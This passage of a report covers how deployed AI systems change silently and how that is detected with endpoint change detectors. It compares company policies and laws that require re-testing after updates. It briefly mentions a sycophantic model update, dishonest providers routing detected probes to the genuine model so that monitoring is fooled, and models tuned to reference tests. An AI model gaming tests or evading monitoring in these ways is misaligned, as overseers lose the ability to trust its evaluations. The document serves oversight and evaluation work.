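| Token probabilities | Probabilities for one token | $0.14 | 0.915 |

Model Equality Testing did badly here because many of the changes were tiny. Token probabilities could reveal a single step of additional training on one example.

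Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, about one per endpoint every 14 months. Of these, 34 affected models with published weights, which customers might expect to be especially stable, and none occurred at OpenAI's 19 endpoints. When the researchers asked four companies about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius AI declined to give details, though Nebius said it made changes regularly. Most of the 37 suspected changes therefore remain unconfirmed.

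The main obstacle is access to the probabilities, since only 23% of the working endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many providers, returned them. The method can also miss changes that affect only later tokens, such as a setting that makes answers end sooner.

### Newer detectors

Three methods from 2026 use only the model's text, so they don't need probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) uses prompts for which two tokens are almost equally likely to come first in the model's answer. At temperature zero, which minimises randomness, a model usually gives the same first token every time. On these "border inputs", the first token varies between the two, and even a tiny change to the model can make it give the same one every time. To find border inputs, the tester sends random short inputs three times each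 and keeps those that produce different answers. After recording 50 answers to each of five border inputs, the tester needs only three new answers per input for each check.

In experiments, this method reached an accuracy of 0.90 for $2.20 a year, compared with 0.88 for $67 a year with the best version of Model Equality Testing. In daily checks of 53 endpoints over 23 days, it found eight lasting changes. One matched an entry in Together AI's public change log for January 29, 2026, when the company redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a newer model with about twice as many parameters. The method doesn't work on every endpoint, because the search found border inputs on only 78% of 131 mostly inexpensive endpoints.

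*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that sends 800 short requests every few hours. It adds up evidence over time instead of judging each check separately, because a daily test with a 5% false-alarm rate would raise about 18 false alarms a year. In trials, the monitor detected a new model, different serving software or lower precision at the next check, but it took 18 checks to detect a reduction in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6.

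Customers who buy through a reseller can use a test from *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) to check whether they are getting the model they were promised. They ask the model to pick from short lists, such as numbers or colours, because models differ in which options they pick most often. Asking five questions 50 times each costs between $0.003 and $0.048 for the four models whose costs Miao and colleagues calculated. The test was right more than 99.5% of the time for those models. Collecting the reference answers for comparison takes another 5,000 requests but costs less than a dollar.

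This test is also sensitive to changes outside the model. When Miao and colleagues added a harmless system prompt or slightly altered the settings, the test often reported a difference for GPT, GLM and DeepSeek models, and less often for Claude. A deployer that uses such a test on its own product therefore needs a new reference after every prompt edit, or the test will keep flagging the deployer's own changes.

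### From an alarm to a cause

An alarm means that the outputs differ, but the cause may be trivial. In December 2025, the monitor by Leshin and colleagues detected a change at the hosting company Parasail, which confirmed that it had moved to another hardware supplier after a machine failed. The new hardware may have altered some answers without affecting any published score.

Gao and colleagues checked how well differences in text predict differences in performance. On a coding test, the distance between two endpoints' outputs explained about 39% of the variation in the gap between their accuracies (R² = 0.392). Some pairs produced very different code but scored almost the same because both nearly always failed. An alarm is therefore a reason to re-test a claim, but it can't show that the claim has become false.

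Outsiders often cannot find out why a deployed system's behaviour has changed. *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, a workshop paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, reviews documents from 13 providers (seven developers and six hosts) and reports four small tests of live systems. None of the providers published all the information an outsider would need to connect a safety evaluation to the system in use, such as the exact version tested, the version behind each API answer and the changes that would call for a new evaluation.

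One of the four tests measured how often answers steer a user towards safety without refusing, which a count of refusals would miss. Another compared endpoints serving DeepSeek V3, and a third compared languages within one deployment. The last repeated prompts over 30 days with randomness kept to a minimum. Behaviour varied in all these respects, but the researchers could not tell why. A different answer on day 20 could come from new weights, an edited system prompt, a stricter filter or different hardware, and all of these can look the same to a customer. To tell these causes apart, the researchers would have needed a record of the provider's changes or a way to hold every other part of the system constant.

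A deployed system may handle a dangerous request well in English and badly in another language even if it has not changed. A safety score measured only in English never covered the other language, and no change detector would reveal the problem.

If a detector raises no alarm, that is also weak evidence that the system is unchanged. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which used Model Equality Testing on unofficial resellers, warns that a pass does not certify that a company serves the right model, because the test covers only the sampled prompts. A dishonest company could recognise the probes and send only those to the genuine model. Even with an honest provider, probes such as the letter "x" or a question about colours won't trigger a biology filter. If the provider tightened that filter, the published refusal rate could become outdated without any detector described here registering a change.

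## What company policies and laws require after a change

Measure 7.6 of the European Union (EU) General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is the most detailed rule on what AI developers must do after they change a model. The code, from July 2025, is voluntary and helps developers comply with the EU's AI Act. The measure is in the code's safety and security chapter, available in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

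The chapter covers only the most advanced general-purpose models, those that pose "systemic risk" under the Act. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The chairs who led the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to follow these rules.

### Measure 7.6 of the EU Code

Before releasing such a model, the developer writes a Model Report for the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The report explains why the model's systemic risks are acceptable and lists foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold.

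Under Measure 7.6, the developer has to update the report if it has "reasonable grounds to believe" that something has materially undermined the explanation. The Code gives five examples of such grounds:

1. One of the conditions listed in the report has come true.
2. The model's abilities, its tendencies or the resources it can use have changed materially, or will do so. Further post-training, additional tools and more inference compute (computation spent on each answer) can all have this effect.
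3. People use the model, or build it into other systems, in materially different ways.
4. The model or a similar one has been involved in a serious incident or a near miss.
5. New developments cast serious doubt on the old tests, testing methods have improved materially, or the assessment seems materially inaccurate for some other reason.

The last two grounds can apply even if the developer has changed nothing. If outside researchers find a much better way to draw out a model's biological knowledge, an old finding that the model cannot help with a weapon may no longer be reliable.

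The deadline depends on what prompted the update. When a developer deliberately changes a model, it must finish the risk assessment and the updated report before releasing the change. In other cases, it has a "reasonable amount of time" after learning of the problem. The developer must send the updated report to the AI Office within five business days of approving it internally. It can take up to 15 more business days if it sends an interim report and the Office believes the developer is acting in good faith.

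In a full assessment, the developer can reuse any part of an earlier assessment that is still appropriate, so it need not repeat every test. For example, OpenAI skipped the self-improvement tests for the August version of GPT-5.6 Sol, which could have complied with the Code if the July results still applied to the new version.

Developers also have to send the AI Office an updated report at least every six months for each model that is among their most capable on the market. They can skip this update in three situations:

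- The model's abilities, tendencies and available resources have not changed since the last report.
- The developer will release a more capable model in less than a month.
- The model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than a suitable reference model for every systemic risk the developer has identified.

Each updated report contains a changelog with a version number, the date, and an explanation of what the developer changed and why. Outsiders often lack this information, and they may still not see it, because the developer has to publish only a summary of the report, and only if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

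Many of the stale claims described so far would not lead to an update under Measure 7.6. If a chatbot gets worse at answering factual questions, for example, its systemic risks probably remain acceptable. The chapter also doesn't bind deployers. A bank that connects a model to its payment system has no duty under the Code, although the model's developer may have one if enough customers do the same.

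### Who has signed and what the EU can enforce

Kroet (2025) reported that about 26 companies were among the first to sign the Code. The list in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) includes Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Of the nine providers that Abraham and Bucknall examined, Meta, DeepSeek and AI21 are not on the list.

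Companies that don't sign the Code still have to comply with the AI Act, but they can show compliance in other ways. The Act requires them to evaluate their most advanced models and to assess and reduce systemic risks. They don't have to follow the six-month interval, because it comes from the Code.

The Commission has been able to enforce these parts of the Act since August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself and order a developer to reduce risks. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* adds that the AI Office can have a model withdrawn from the market but prefers to talk to the developer first.

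The lawyer Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24. Providers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions about their duties.

The fines are for violating the Act, not the Code. A signatory that misses a six-month update weakens its easiest way of showing that it complies with the Act, but the Commission would still have to establish that it broke the Act.

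Managers at each company decide whether a change is serious enough for an update. To keep that decision from resting only with people who want to launch, the Code recommends that the executive who monitors risk management not also run research or product development. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) provides a detailed checklist for dividing these responsibilities.

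### Anthropic's move from numbers to reports

Under version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on July 8, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all models that are publicly available on a chosen date no more than 30 days before publication. It also covers internal models if they pose much greater risks of certain kinds than the models in earlier reports. Anthropic describes its test results and safeguards for these models and explains whether it considers the overall risk justified.

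Between Risk Reports, Anthropic must also publish an analysis within 30 days if it releases a model that it judges significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed publicly. The same deadline applies if it finds that an internal model poses significantly greater risks, either from automated AI research or from acting against its developers' intentions in a high-stakes setting. Adding a tool to an existing model does not by itself require such an analysis, though the next Risk Report should cover the effect if it matters.

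Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer (the employee in charge of the policy) approve each report. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, normally receive it afterwards. They have to approve it themselves if Anthropic's case depends heavily on arguing that its models add little to the risk from competitors' models.

Anthropic must get an outside review only if the Trust requests one or if a heavily redacted report covers a model that could largely automate AI research. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund welcome the reports because they cover internal models and include the company's reasoning, but warn that Anthropic will "effectively be grading its own homework".

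The earlier version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), had numerical triggers for testing. A model needed a comprehensive assessment if either of these was true:

- Automated tests in risky areas showed a gain equivalent to at least four times the effective compute of the last model that had been through such an assessment.
- Six months' worth of fine-tuning and other improvements had accumulated since then.

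Effective compute combines the amount of computation with the efficiency of the training methods, so doubling both increases it fourfold. Each model was compared with the last fully assessed one, so smaller gains added up. A threefold gain would not have required the assessment, but a further twofold gain would have, by bringing the total to sixfold. Anthropic measured the other improvements in calendar time because it had no precise way to estimate their effect.

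The old rule was clearer about when to test, but outsiders could hardly check whether it was followed because they lacked the effective compute figures. Under the new rule, anyone can see whether a Risk Report appeared within six months, but it is much harder to check whether Anthropic was right that a new model was not "significantly more capable".

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company meets legal requirements in California and the EU. Before deploying a covered model, OpenAI tests whether the model may have reached a higher level of risk. As the EU Code requires, it also records conditions under which its justification for deployment may no longer hold. OpenAI treats the result of a one-time test as a lower bound on what people may later get the model to do.

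The other policy, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), covers new models and some changes to existing ones. OpenAI must reassess a model if its deployment changes so much that the old report no longer reasonably applies, for example because customers can now fine-tune it or it has major new features. OpenAI must also reassess a model after an incremental update that brings an unexpectedly large gain in capability. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, and the company's leadership decides. The framework sets no fixed interval for re-testing.

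OpenAI can announce a worrying result quickly. Its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated August 7, announced that the company could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra. OpenAI had reached that conclusion the previous night, about four weeks before the model's launch.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) requires a full assessment of dangerous capabilities before a new frontier model's first external release, except for low-risk releases such as those to a few trusted testers. A later version needs another full assessment only if it has meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance, and Google DeepMind also believes that this could materially undermine its reasons for considering the risks acceptable.

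To check the first condition, the company compares the model after each round of post-training with the last version that had a full assessment, so it should notice a series of small gains. It compares general benchmark scores and features such as the model's size and the kinds of input it can handle.

Neither condition mentions new tools or scaffolds, but Google DeepMind tries to allow for them in advance by testing models with scaffolds and extra computation to estimate what later systems built on them could do. If the tests use strong enough scaffolds and enough computation, a deployer can add a better tool without making the result outdated. Otherwise, a better tool could make the result outdated, and neither condition clearly requires a new assessment when only the tools have changed. An outside review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, criticizes the framework for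 relying on internal judgement with little external accountability.

All three companies once had more specific rules. OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, called for tests whenever effective compute more than doubled. Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, aimed for tests at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning. Some companies have never published such a rule. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compared twelve companies' policies and found that nine address how often to test.

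### California's SB 53

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), in effect since January 2026, covers developers of "frontier models", which it defines as foundation models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. A developer must publish a transparency report on its website before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The report, which can be a system card, includes the release date, intended uses and restrictions.

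Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the role of any outside evaluators. They must publish a framework that explains how they assess and manage such risks, review it at least once a year, and publish any material change within 30 days, with their reasons.

SB 53 does not define "substantially modified", but it requires large developers to explain in their frameworks how they decide whether a model has changed enough to need a new report. A company can therefore choose a lenient definition, although it has to follow what it has published. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

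SB 53 mainly requires disclosure. A large developer has to summarize the risk assessments it carries out under its own framework. If that framework doesn't call for a new test after an update, the law doesn't clearly require one.

### High-risk systems in the EU

The EU AI Act has separate rules for AI systems in sensitive areas, such as software that ranks job applicants or assesses whether people can repay a loan. Providers of these "high-risk" systems must carry out a conformity assessment to show that the systems meet requirements on accuracy, human oversight, documentation and other matters.

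After a "substantial modification", the provider has to repeat the conformity assessment. The Act defines this as a change that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Suppose a company sells software for ranking job applicants and replaces the underlying language model. If it had not planned for this and the new model makes the rankings less accurate, it would probably need a new assessment, but it would not need one for a new colour scheme.

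If a system continues to learn after release, its provider can describe future changes and their effects on performance in the original assessment. Changes covered this way don't count as substantial modifications.

These rules can also apply to a deployer. If an employer buys the ranking software and substantially modifies it, the employer takes on the provider's duties. The same can happen when a company turns a general chatbot into a system for deciding who gets a loan.

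These obligations were originally due to apply from August 2026. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them to as late as December 2027, or August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Mätzler's description of the rules that started on August 2, 2026 includes general-purpose models, transparency and prohibited practices but not high-risk systems, which is consistent with a delay. The proposal does not affect the Commission's powers over general-purpose models.

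### Medical devices with changes approved in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve future changes to an AI medical device along with the tests each change must pass. The manufacturer describes both in a predetermined change control plan, which it submits when it applies to sell the device. Congress gave the FDA explicit authority for these plans in 2022, and the agency published its final guidance for AI devices in December 2024.

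A plan has three parts. The manufacturer describes the specific changes it expects to make. It then sets out a protocol for each change, including the data, the retraining method, the performance tests and the pass marks. Finally, it assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, individually and together.

Suppose a company sells software that detects signs of stroke in brain scans. Its plan allows retraining on images from new types of scanner if the new version still detects at least 90% of strokes in a specified test set and raises no more false alarms than before. Under the plan, the company can release a retrained version without another application if it detects 92% of strokes and meets the false-alarm limit, but not if it detects 88%. The company would need a new application to make the software detect brain tumours too, because that changes what the device is for.

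This rule is the most precise of those discussed here. The FDA and the manufacturer agree on the change, the test and the pass mark before anyone knows the result, so the manufacturer can't lower the standard after a disappointing test. Users also get information about updates through the device's labelling.

The approach would be harder to apply to a general-purpose chatbot. Stroke software has one main task and a measurable error rate, but people use ChatGPT for thousands of tasks. A developer could still make such plans for particular claims or risks. A deployer with a narrow product, such as an assistant for refund questions, could make one quite easily.

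### Advertising claims and the Workado order

Advertising law applies to much smaller companies than the EU Code or SB 53 do. In April 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused Workado, which sold a tool for detecting AI-written text, of making misleading claims. Workado had advertised 98% accuracy, but according to the FTC, independent testing found only 53% on general-purpose content. The company had told customers that it developed the tool with a wide range of texts, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries, but the model worked well only for academic writing.

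The FTC finalized its settlement with Workado in August 2025. Workado may no longer make claims about how well its detection products work unless it has competent and reliable evidence when it makes them. It must also keep that evidence, tell eligible customers about the settlement and report to the FTC on its compliance.

Workado's claim was unsupported from the start rather than outdated, but the requirement also matters for claims that were once true. If a company replaces its model and keeps advertising the old accuracy figure, its earlier test may no longer be adequate evidence. The order binds only Workado, but US law prohibits deceptive advertising in general, and the FTC expects advertisers to have a reasonable basis for objective claims.

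### The rules compared

| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Who decides | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code, Measure 7.6 | The case for acceptable risk may no longer hold, or six months have passed | Before release for deliberate changes; otherwise a "reasonable" time; every six months for top models, with exceptions | Developer; the AI Office can intervene under the Act | A summary, if needed to assess or reduce the risk |
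| Anthropic, version 3.4 | A significantly more capable public model, a significantly riskier internal model, or the regular schedule | At release; within 30 days of the finding; every three to six months | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Risk Report or analysis, with redactions |
| OpenAI | A new frontier model, a major change in deployment, or an unexpectedly large gain | Before deployment | Company leadership, advised by an internal group | Usually a system card |
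| Google DeepMind | A material gain that could undermine the case for acceptable risk | Before external release | The company | Usually a model card |
| California's SB 53 | A new or substantially modified frontier model | Before or at deployment | Developer, using its own criteria; attorney general enforces | Transparency report |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | An unplanned change that affects compliance, or a new purpose | Before the modified system is on the market or in use | Provider; for some systems an outside body | An entry in an EU database for many systems |
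| FDA change plans | A change described in the plan; other significant changes need a new application | Before release | FDA approves the plan; manufacturer runs the tests | Summary of the plan, updated labelling |
| FTC order against Workado | A claim about how well a detection product works | Evidence must exist when Workado makes the claim | Workado; the FTC enforces | The order, but not necessarily the evidence |

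Only the FDA's plans contain a pass mark that a regulator has approved in advance. Under most of the other rules, the company that wants to release a change also decides whether the change is important enough to require a new assessment.

### What counts as "material"

The EU Code uses "materially" in three of its five examples but does not define how large a change must be to count as material. "Significantly" in Anthropic's policy and "substantially" in SB 53 raise the same problem. Suppose an update raises a model's success rate on a difficult hacking test from 20% to 26%. One developer could call this a 30% improvement and run a full assessment, while another could call it a six-point increase, within the usual variation between versions, and release the update without one.

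The choice of baseline can matter as much as the definition. For example, a developer might consider a relative gain of 10% material and release five updates that each raise a score by 8%, taking it from 30 to about 44. None of the updates is material if the developer compares each version only with the one before, but the second already exceeds the limit if the developer compares it with the last version it fully assessed. Google DeepMind's framework specifies the last assessed version. The Code does so only for its six-month rule, which lets a developer skip updating its report if nothing has changed since the last one.

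The rules also differ in whose opinion counts. Under the Code, a developer must act when it has "reasonable grounds" for concern, so the AI Office can argue that a careful company would have noticed a problem. The condition in Google DeepMind's framework depends on what the company itself believes. Anthropic's 30-day deadline starts when the company determines that an internal model poses much greater risks. If staff need two months to reach that conclusion, the public may wait three months for the analysis.

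Numerical thresholds also have problems. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies another developer's general-purpose model normally becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original training. This rule is easy to apply, but it doesn't measure how much the modification changes the model's performance. Davidson and colleagues found that tools and other additions can improve performance considerably with little or no training.

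Companies also find it hard to write lasting definitions. Anthropic introduced a new threshold for automated AI research in February 2026, clarified it in April and revised it again in July. In the July changelog, it said the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Anthropic had dropped fixed tests in 2024, arguing that they could miss new risks or be stricter than necessary.

These difficulties justify some room for judgement, but they don't justify leaving the whole decision until after the change. Before an update, a developer can state how large a change it would treat as material, on which tests, and compared with which version. SB 53 encourages this by requiring large developers to publish their method, and the Code does so by requiring a list of conditions that would undermine the safety case. Researchers have also proposed measurable thresholds that would apply to all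 companies.

### The dispute over six-month reports

While experts were drafting the Code, some in the industry opposed fixed reporting dates. *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, a position paper in the German parliament's lobby register, called six-monthly compliance reports "not risk-based" and argued that they would take safety engineers and researchers away from more useful work to produce redundant documents. It proposed that developers update their Model Reports only after major shifts in a model's risk.

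Anthropic's experience supports part of this objection. Its first policy required tests every three months. In a review of the policy's first year, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that it had finished one round three days late and that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as letting it reason step by step. Anthropic considered the risk from these lapses minimal. It extended the interval to six months because the shorter one had led teams to test often instead of testing thoroughly and improving their methods.

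The objection is weaker against the final Code, which requires updates every six months only for a developer's most capable models. A developer can reuse assessments that are still appropriate, and it doesn't need to send an update if the model's abilities, tendencies and tools haven't changed. The remaining work is mostly on models that have changed, for which a new report is less likely to be redundant.

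A fixed date is also useful because many small changes can add up without any of them seeming major. Under the industry proposal, a developer would have to report a major shift only after recognizing one. A fixed date requires someone to review the combined effect of six months of updates. Anthropic still publishes its Risk Reports on a schedule, even though it has given up its numerical triggers for testing.

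However, a six-month deadline is too long to be the main safeguard. OpenAI replaced GPT-5.5 Instant in ChatGPT after three months, so the deadline would have come too late for its ChatGPT users. For models replaced this quickly, the duty to complete an assessment before releasing a deliberate change matters much more, and it depends on the developer recognizing that the change is material.

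## Choosing triggers and a schedule for re-testing

A company can set a stricter rule for its own claims than policies and laws require. The rule should state which changes call for a new test, how much of the original testing to repeat, and how long a claim may stand when nothing seems to have changed. People will rely on stale claims if the rule is too loose, but an overly strict rule will make staff spend their time repeating tests instead of improving them, as happened at Anthropic when its policy required tests every three months.

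### Re-testing only what depends on the change

Most updates affect only some of a system's published claims. Reynolds (2026) argues in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* that an update calls for new evidence only where it changes the object of a claim, the test conditions or the assumptions behind it. In Reynolds's invented example, a law firm in Ontario uses an AI system to draft research memos, and lawyers review every draft. The firm measures how many drafts contain a serious error and how many memos still contain one after review.

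The firm needs to retest only the second figure if it changes its instructions to reviewers, but both figures if it replaces the model. Even then, it can often reuse its rule for selecting requests, its scoring procedure and its lists of the court decisions that each memo must cite, so retesting should cost less than the first test.

The share of errors that reviewers catch can depend on the model, which is easy to miss. Suppose the lawyers catch 90% of the errors in drafts. Reynolds describes a case in which weaker systems mostly invent citations, which any reviewer can catch, while stronger ones mostly leave out an important court decision, which reviewers can't find by checking the citations in the draft. Switching to a stronger model could then lower the share of errors the lawyers catch, even if they work exactly as before. The firm should therefore list the model among the things that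 the 90% figure depends on.

*R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) turns this principle into a lookup table. For each piece of evidence, a company records which parts of the system it depends on and whether each dependency is critical, relevant or peripheral. When a part changes, the company classifies the change as a patch, a minor change or a major change. If the dependency is critical, a patch requires a person to check whether the evidence still holds, a minor change requires a re-test, and a major change invalidates the evidence. Each weaker level of dependency makes the consequence one step milder. In Srivastava's invented example of a refund assistant, a major model update invalidates only one of four pieces of evidence.

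Leaving the list of dependencies blank doesn't save a company work, because any change larger than a patch then requires a re-test. Srivastava has not tested the scheme in practice, and it still depends on someone judging the size of a change correctly. OpenAI expected its sycophantic GPT-4o update to have a subtle effect, and Anthropic's harmful edit to Claude Code was two sentences long. Classing a change by what it could affect is safer than classing it by how much text or code it alters.

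### From the type of change to the test

The table below uses four levels of testing. The first is no testing, which is enough for some changes. The second is a quick regression set, a small, fixed selection of test items that can reveal an obvious loss of ability within minutes or hours. The third is a full re-test, which repeats the original test at its original size. The fourth is a renewed search for new abilities, in which testers try hard to make the system do what its documentation says it cannot do.

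| Change | Required test | Claims to check |
|---|---|---|
| New page design, or anything else that never reaches the model | None | None |
| Spelling correction in the system prompt, or new hardware at the host | Quick regression set | All |
| New or deleted documents in the search store | Quick regression set, with new correct answers where the facts have changed | Accuracy on the affected topics |
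| New instruction in the system prompt | Full re-test | Any behaviour the instruction could affect |
| Lower reasoning effort | Full re-test | "Can do" claims and rates |
| Tighter or looser filter | Full re-test | Refusal rates and success rates in the filtered subjects |
| New snapshot, chosen by the deployer or reached through an alias | Full re-test and renewed search | All |
| New tool, stronger scaffold or higher effort | Renewed search, and full re-test of affected rates | "Cannot do" claims and safety arguments that rely on them |
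| Permission to act without a person's approval | Full re-test and renewed search | Rates of harmful actions |
| Unexplained alarm from a change detector | Quick regression set | All |
| Serious incident | Full re-test, with new items based on the incident | Claims that the incident calls into question |

If the quick regression set shows a loss, the company runs a full re-test. The table is a suggestion based on the failures described earlier, not a tested standard. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) makes a similar division for robots. It recommends targeted regression tests for minor changes and possibly a new evaluation of the whole system when a robot gets a different body or more physical authority. It also warns against releasing an update only because the average benchmark score has improved.

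A new snapshot requires the most re-testing because almost every claim depends on the model's weights. The regression set should cover every important published claim, because an update can change scores it was not meant to affect, as happened with GPT-5 Instant's factual accuracy.

### Abraham and Bucknall's three triggers

Abraham and Bucknall propose three triggers to replace vague terms such as "material change" in regulation.

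| Trigger | What sets it off | What the provider must do |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A score moves past a limit on a set of benchmarks, refusals change significantly on a fixed safety test, or a new dangerous ability appears | Evaluate the model fully again |
| Drift | Answers to a large set of prompts move further from earlier ones than a calibrated limit allows | Update the documentation |
| Component | The provider changes the system prompt, filters, retrieval, routing, tools, computation budget or tokenizer (which splits text into tokens) | Log and disclose the change within a fixed period |

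To use the capability trigger, a provider must run the same benchmarks and safety tests on every version. For the drift trigger, it needs stored answers and a measure of how much answers vary when nothing has changed. The drift trigger could have detected the formatting marks that GPT-4 began putting around its code in June 2023, because one of the suggested measures is how often a model's output follows a required structure.

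The component trigger is the easiest to apply, because it needs only a change log. It also covers changes that leave the weights untouched, such as the edits to Grok's system prompt. However, it requires only disclosure, so a provider could connect a powerful new tool, announce it on time and run no test. The capability trigger would not help, because nobody can know that an ability has appeared until someone looks for it. A company that adopts these triggers should therefore also test the system when a component changes, as in the table above.

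Abraham and Bucknall describe their thresholds as illustrative and leave open which behaviours matter and how much drift is too much. They also expect that providers may tune their models to the reference tests while other behaviour changes unnoticed. Replacing the tests regularly, or letting qualified outsiders use secret prompts, would reduce this problem but not remove it.

If a company replaces its whole test, the new scores are hard to compare with the score at launch. It can instead keep one part of the test fixed for comparison and replace the other part to check for tuning. The proposal works best for hosted models, because people who download an open model can change it without the original developer's knowledge.

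### Small losses that add up

Suppose the online shop's assistant answers 82% of refund questions correctly at launch, and the shop accepts any update that loses less than 2 points. The next five updates each lose 1.5 points. All of them pass, but the assistant now scores 74.5%, 7.5 points below the published figure. If the shop had also applied the 2-point limit to the total loss since launch, it would have stopped the second update, which brought that loss to 3 points.

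Comparing results with those at launch also makes the decline easier to detect. The shop's 500-question test is too small to reliably detect a loss of 1.5 points, but it is much more likely to detect a loss of 7.5 points.

Drug researchers call this problem "bio-creep", which occurs when each new drug only has to be about as good as the one before. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) simulated it for software that diagnoses patients in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*. They measured sensitivity (the share of ill patients the software detects) and specificity (the share of healthy patients it correctly clears). An update could lose up to 5 points on one measure if it improved the other.

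In the first simulation, each update lowered one measure by 2.5 points and raised the other by 1.25, and the measure that fell alternated from one update to the next. Every pair of updates therefore left both measures 1.25 points lower. When Feng and colleagues compared each version only with the last approved one, both measures ended well below their launch values.

Comparing new versions only with the launch version caused a different problem. In the second simulation, the software improved for fifteen rounds and then alternated between ten rounds of decline and ten of improvement. Once the software was far better than at launch, it could lose most of its gains and still pass. Comparing only with the launch version worked about as badly as approving every version.

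Feng and colleagues propose comparing each new version with all previously approved versions. This prevented the slow decline in the first simulation. In the second, comparing only with the last version gave the best average performance, partly because the stricter rules also demanded stronger statistical evidence for each update. A company therefore has to weigh protection from slow decline against the risk of delaying good updates.

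The most important baseline for a published claim is the figure that readers see. If the shop raises its published figure from 82% to 88% after an improvement, it should measure later losses from 88%. For "cannot do" claims, it should add up small gains in the same way.

Under Srivastava's lookup table, a long series of patches could pass without a re-test. Srivastava leaves each company to set a limit on the patches' combined effect. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) recommends comparing a new configuration's safety with that of the prior one. This comparison needs such a limit too. The paper also calls for evidence with timestamps and links to earlier versions, which would make it possible to compare the new configuration with versions older than the prior one.

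### Why a calendar is also necessary

Triggers work only if someone notices the event, and deployers' logs and change detectors both miss some changes to filters, routing, web pages or outside tools.

A claim can also become outdated while the system stays the same, for example when someone publishes a better way to prompt the model. Srivastava and Sah (2026) note in *The AI Evaluability Gap* that new abilities can surface simply because many people use a model. A developer can review such discoveries every few months and decide whether to search for abilities again.

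People also adapt to AI systems. Srivastava and Sah give the example of insurance underwriters who rely on a system's recommendations for ten years and lose the independent judgement they had when the company first tested the system. A claim that the underwriters and the system together make few errors could then become false even though nobody has changed the software.

The test itself can also become outdated. Models may reach nearly perfect scores, so the test no longer distinguishes between them, or its questions may end up in training data. Reuel and colleagues recommend that test makers decide in advance which of these events require a review of the test. A company that only repeats its old test might never notice these events, so a scheduled review should include the questions as well as the score.

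### How long a claim stays stale between tests

To calculate what a schedule can achieve, let r be the average number of changes per month that make the claim false, and let T be the number of months between tests. Assume the claim is correct just after each test.

If damaging changes arrive at random, at an average rate of r per month, the chance that none arrives in any of n short, equal periods covering the next t months is (1 − rt/n)ⁿ. As the periods become shorter, this approaches e^(−rt), the probability that the claim is still correct after t months.

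The average of this probability between one test and the next is

(1/T) ∫₀ᵀ e^(−rt) dt = (1 − e^(−rT)) / (rT).

The claim is stale for the rest of the time:

**stale share = 1 − (1 − e^(−rT)) / (rT)**

If there is one damaging change every two months, r is 0.5 per month. With tests every six months, rT is 3 and the stale share is 1 − (1 − 0.050)/3, or 68%. Monthly tests reduce it to 21%.

| Average time between damaging changes | Monthly tests | Every 3 months | Every 6 months | Yearly tests |
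|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 21% | 48% | 68% | 83% |
| 6 months | 8% | 21% | 37% | 57% |
| 14 months | 3% | 10% | 19% | 33% |

Cho and Garcia-Molina, in *Synchronizing a Database to Improve Freshness*, derived the formula for stored copies of web pages, which go out of date when the original page changes. Using data from 270 websites, they found that random arrivals described page changes well. According to *A Scalable Crawling Algorithm Utilizing Noisy Change-Indicating Signals* (2025), random arrivals are still the most common assumption in research on how often to revisit pages.

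The formula makes four assumptions that may not hold for AI systems:

- Damaging changes arrive independently and at a constant average rate. Real updates often come in clusters, for example around a launch. Several may then hit a claim that is already stale, in which case the formula overstates the stale share.
- A stale claim remains stale until the next test. Anthropic withdrew its harmful Claude Code instruction after four days, so claims about the product's quality could become correct again without a scheduled test.
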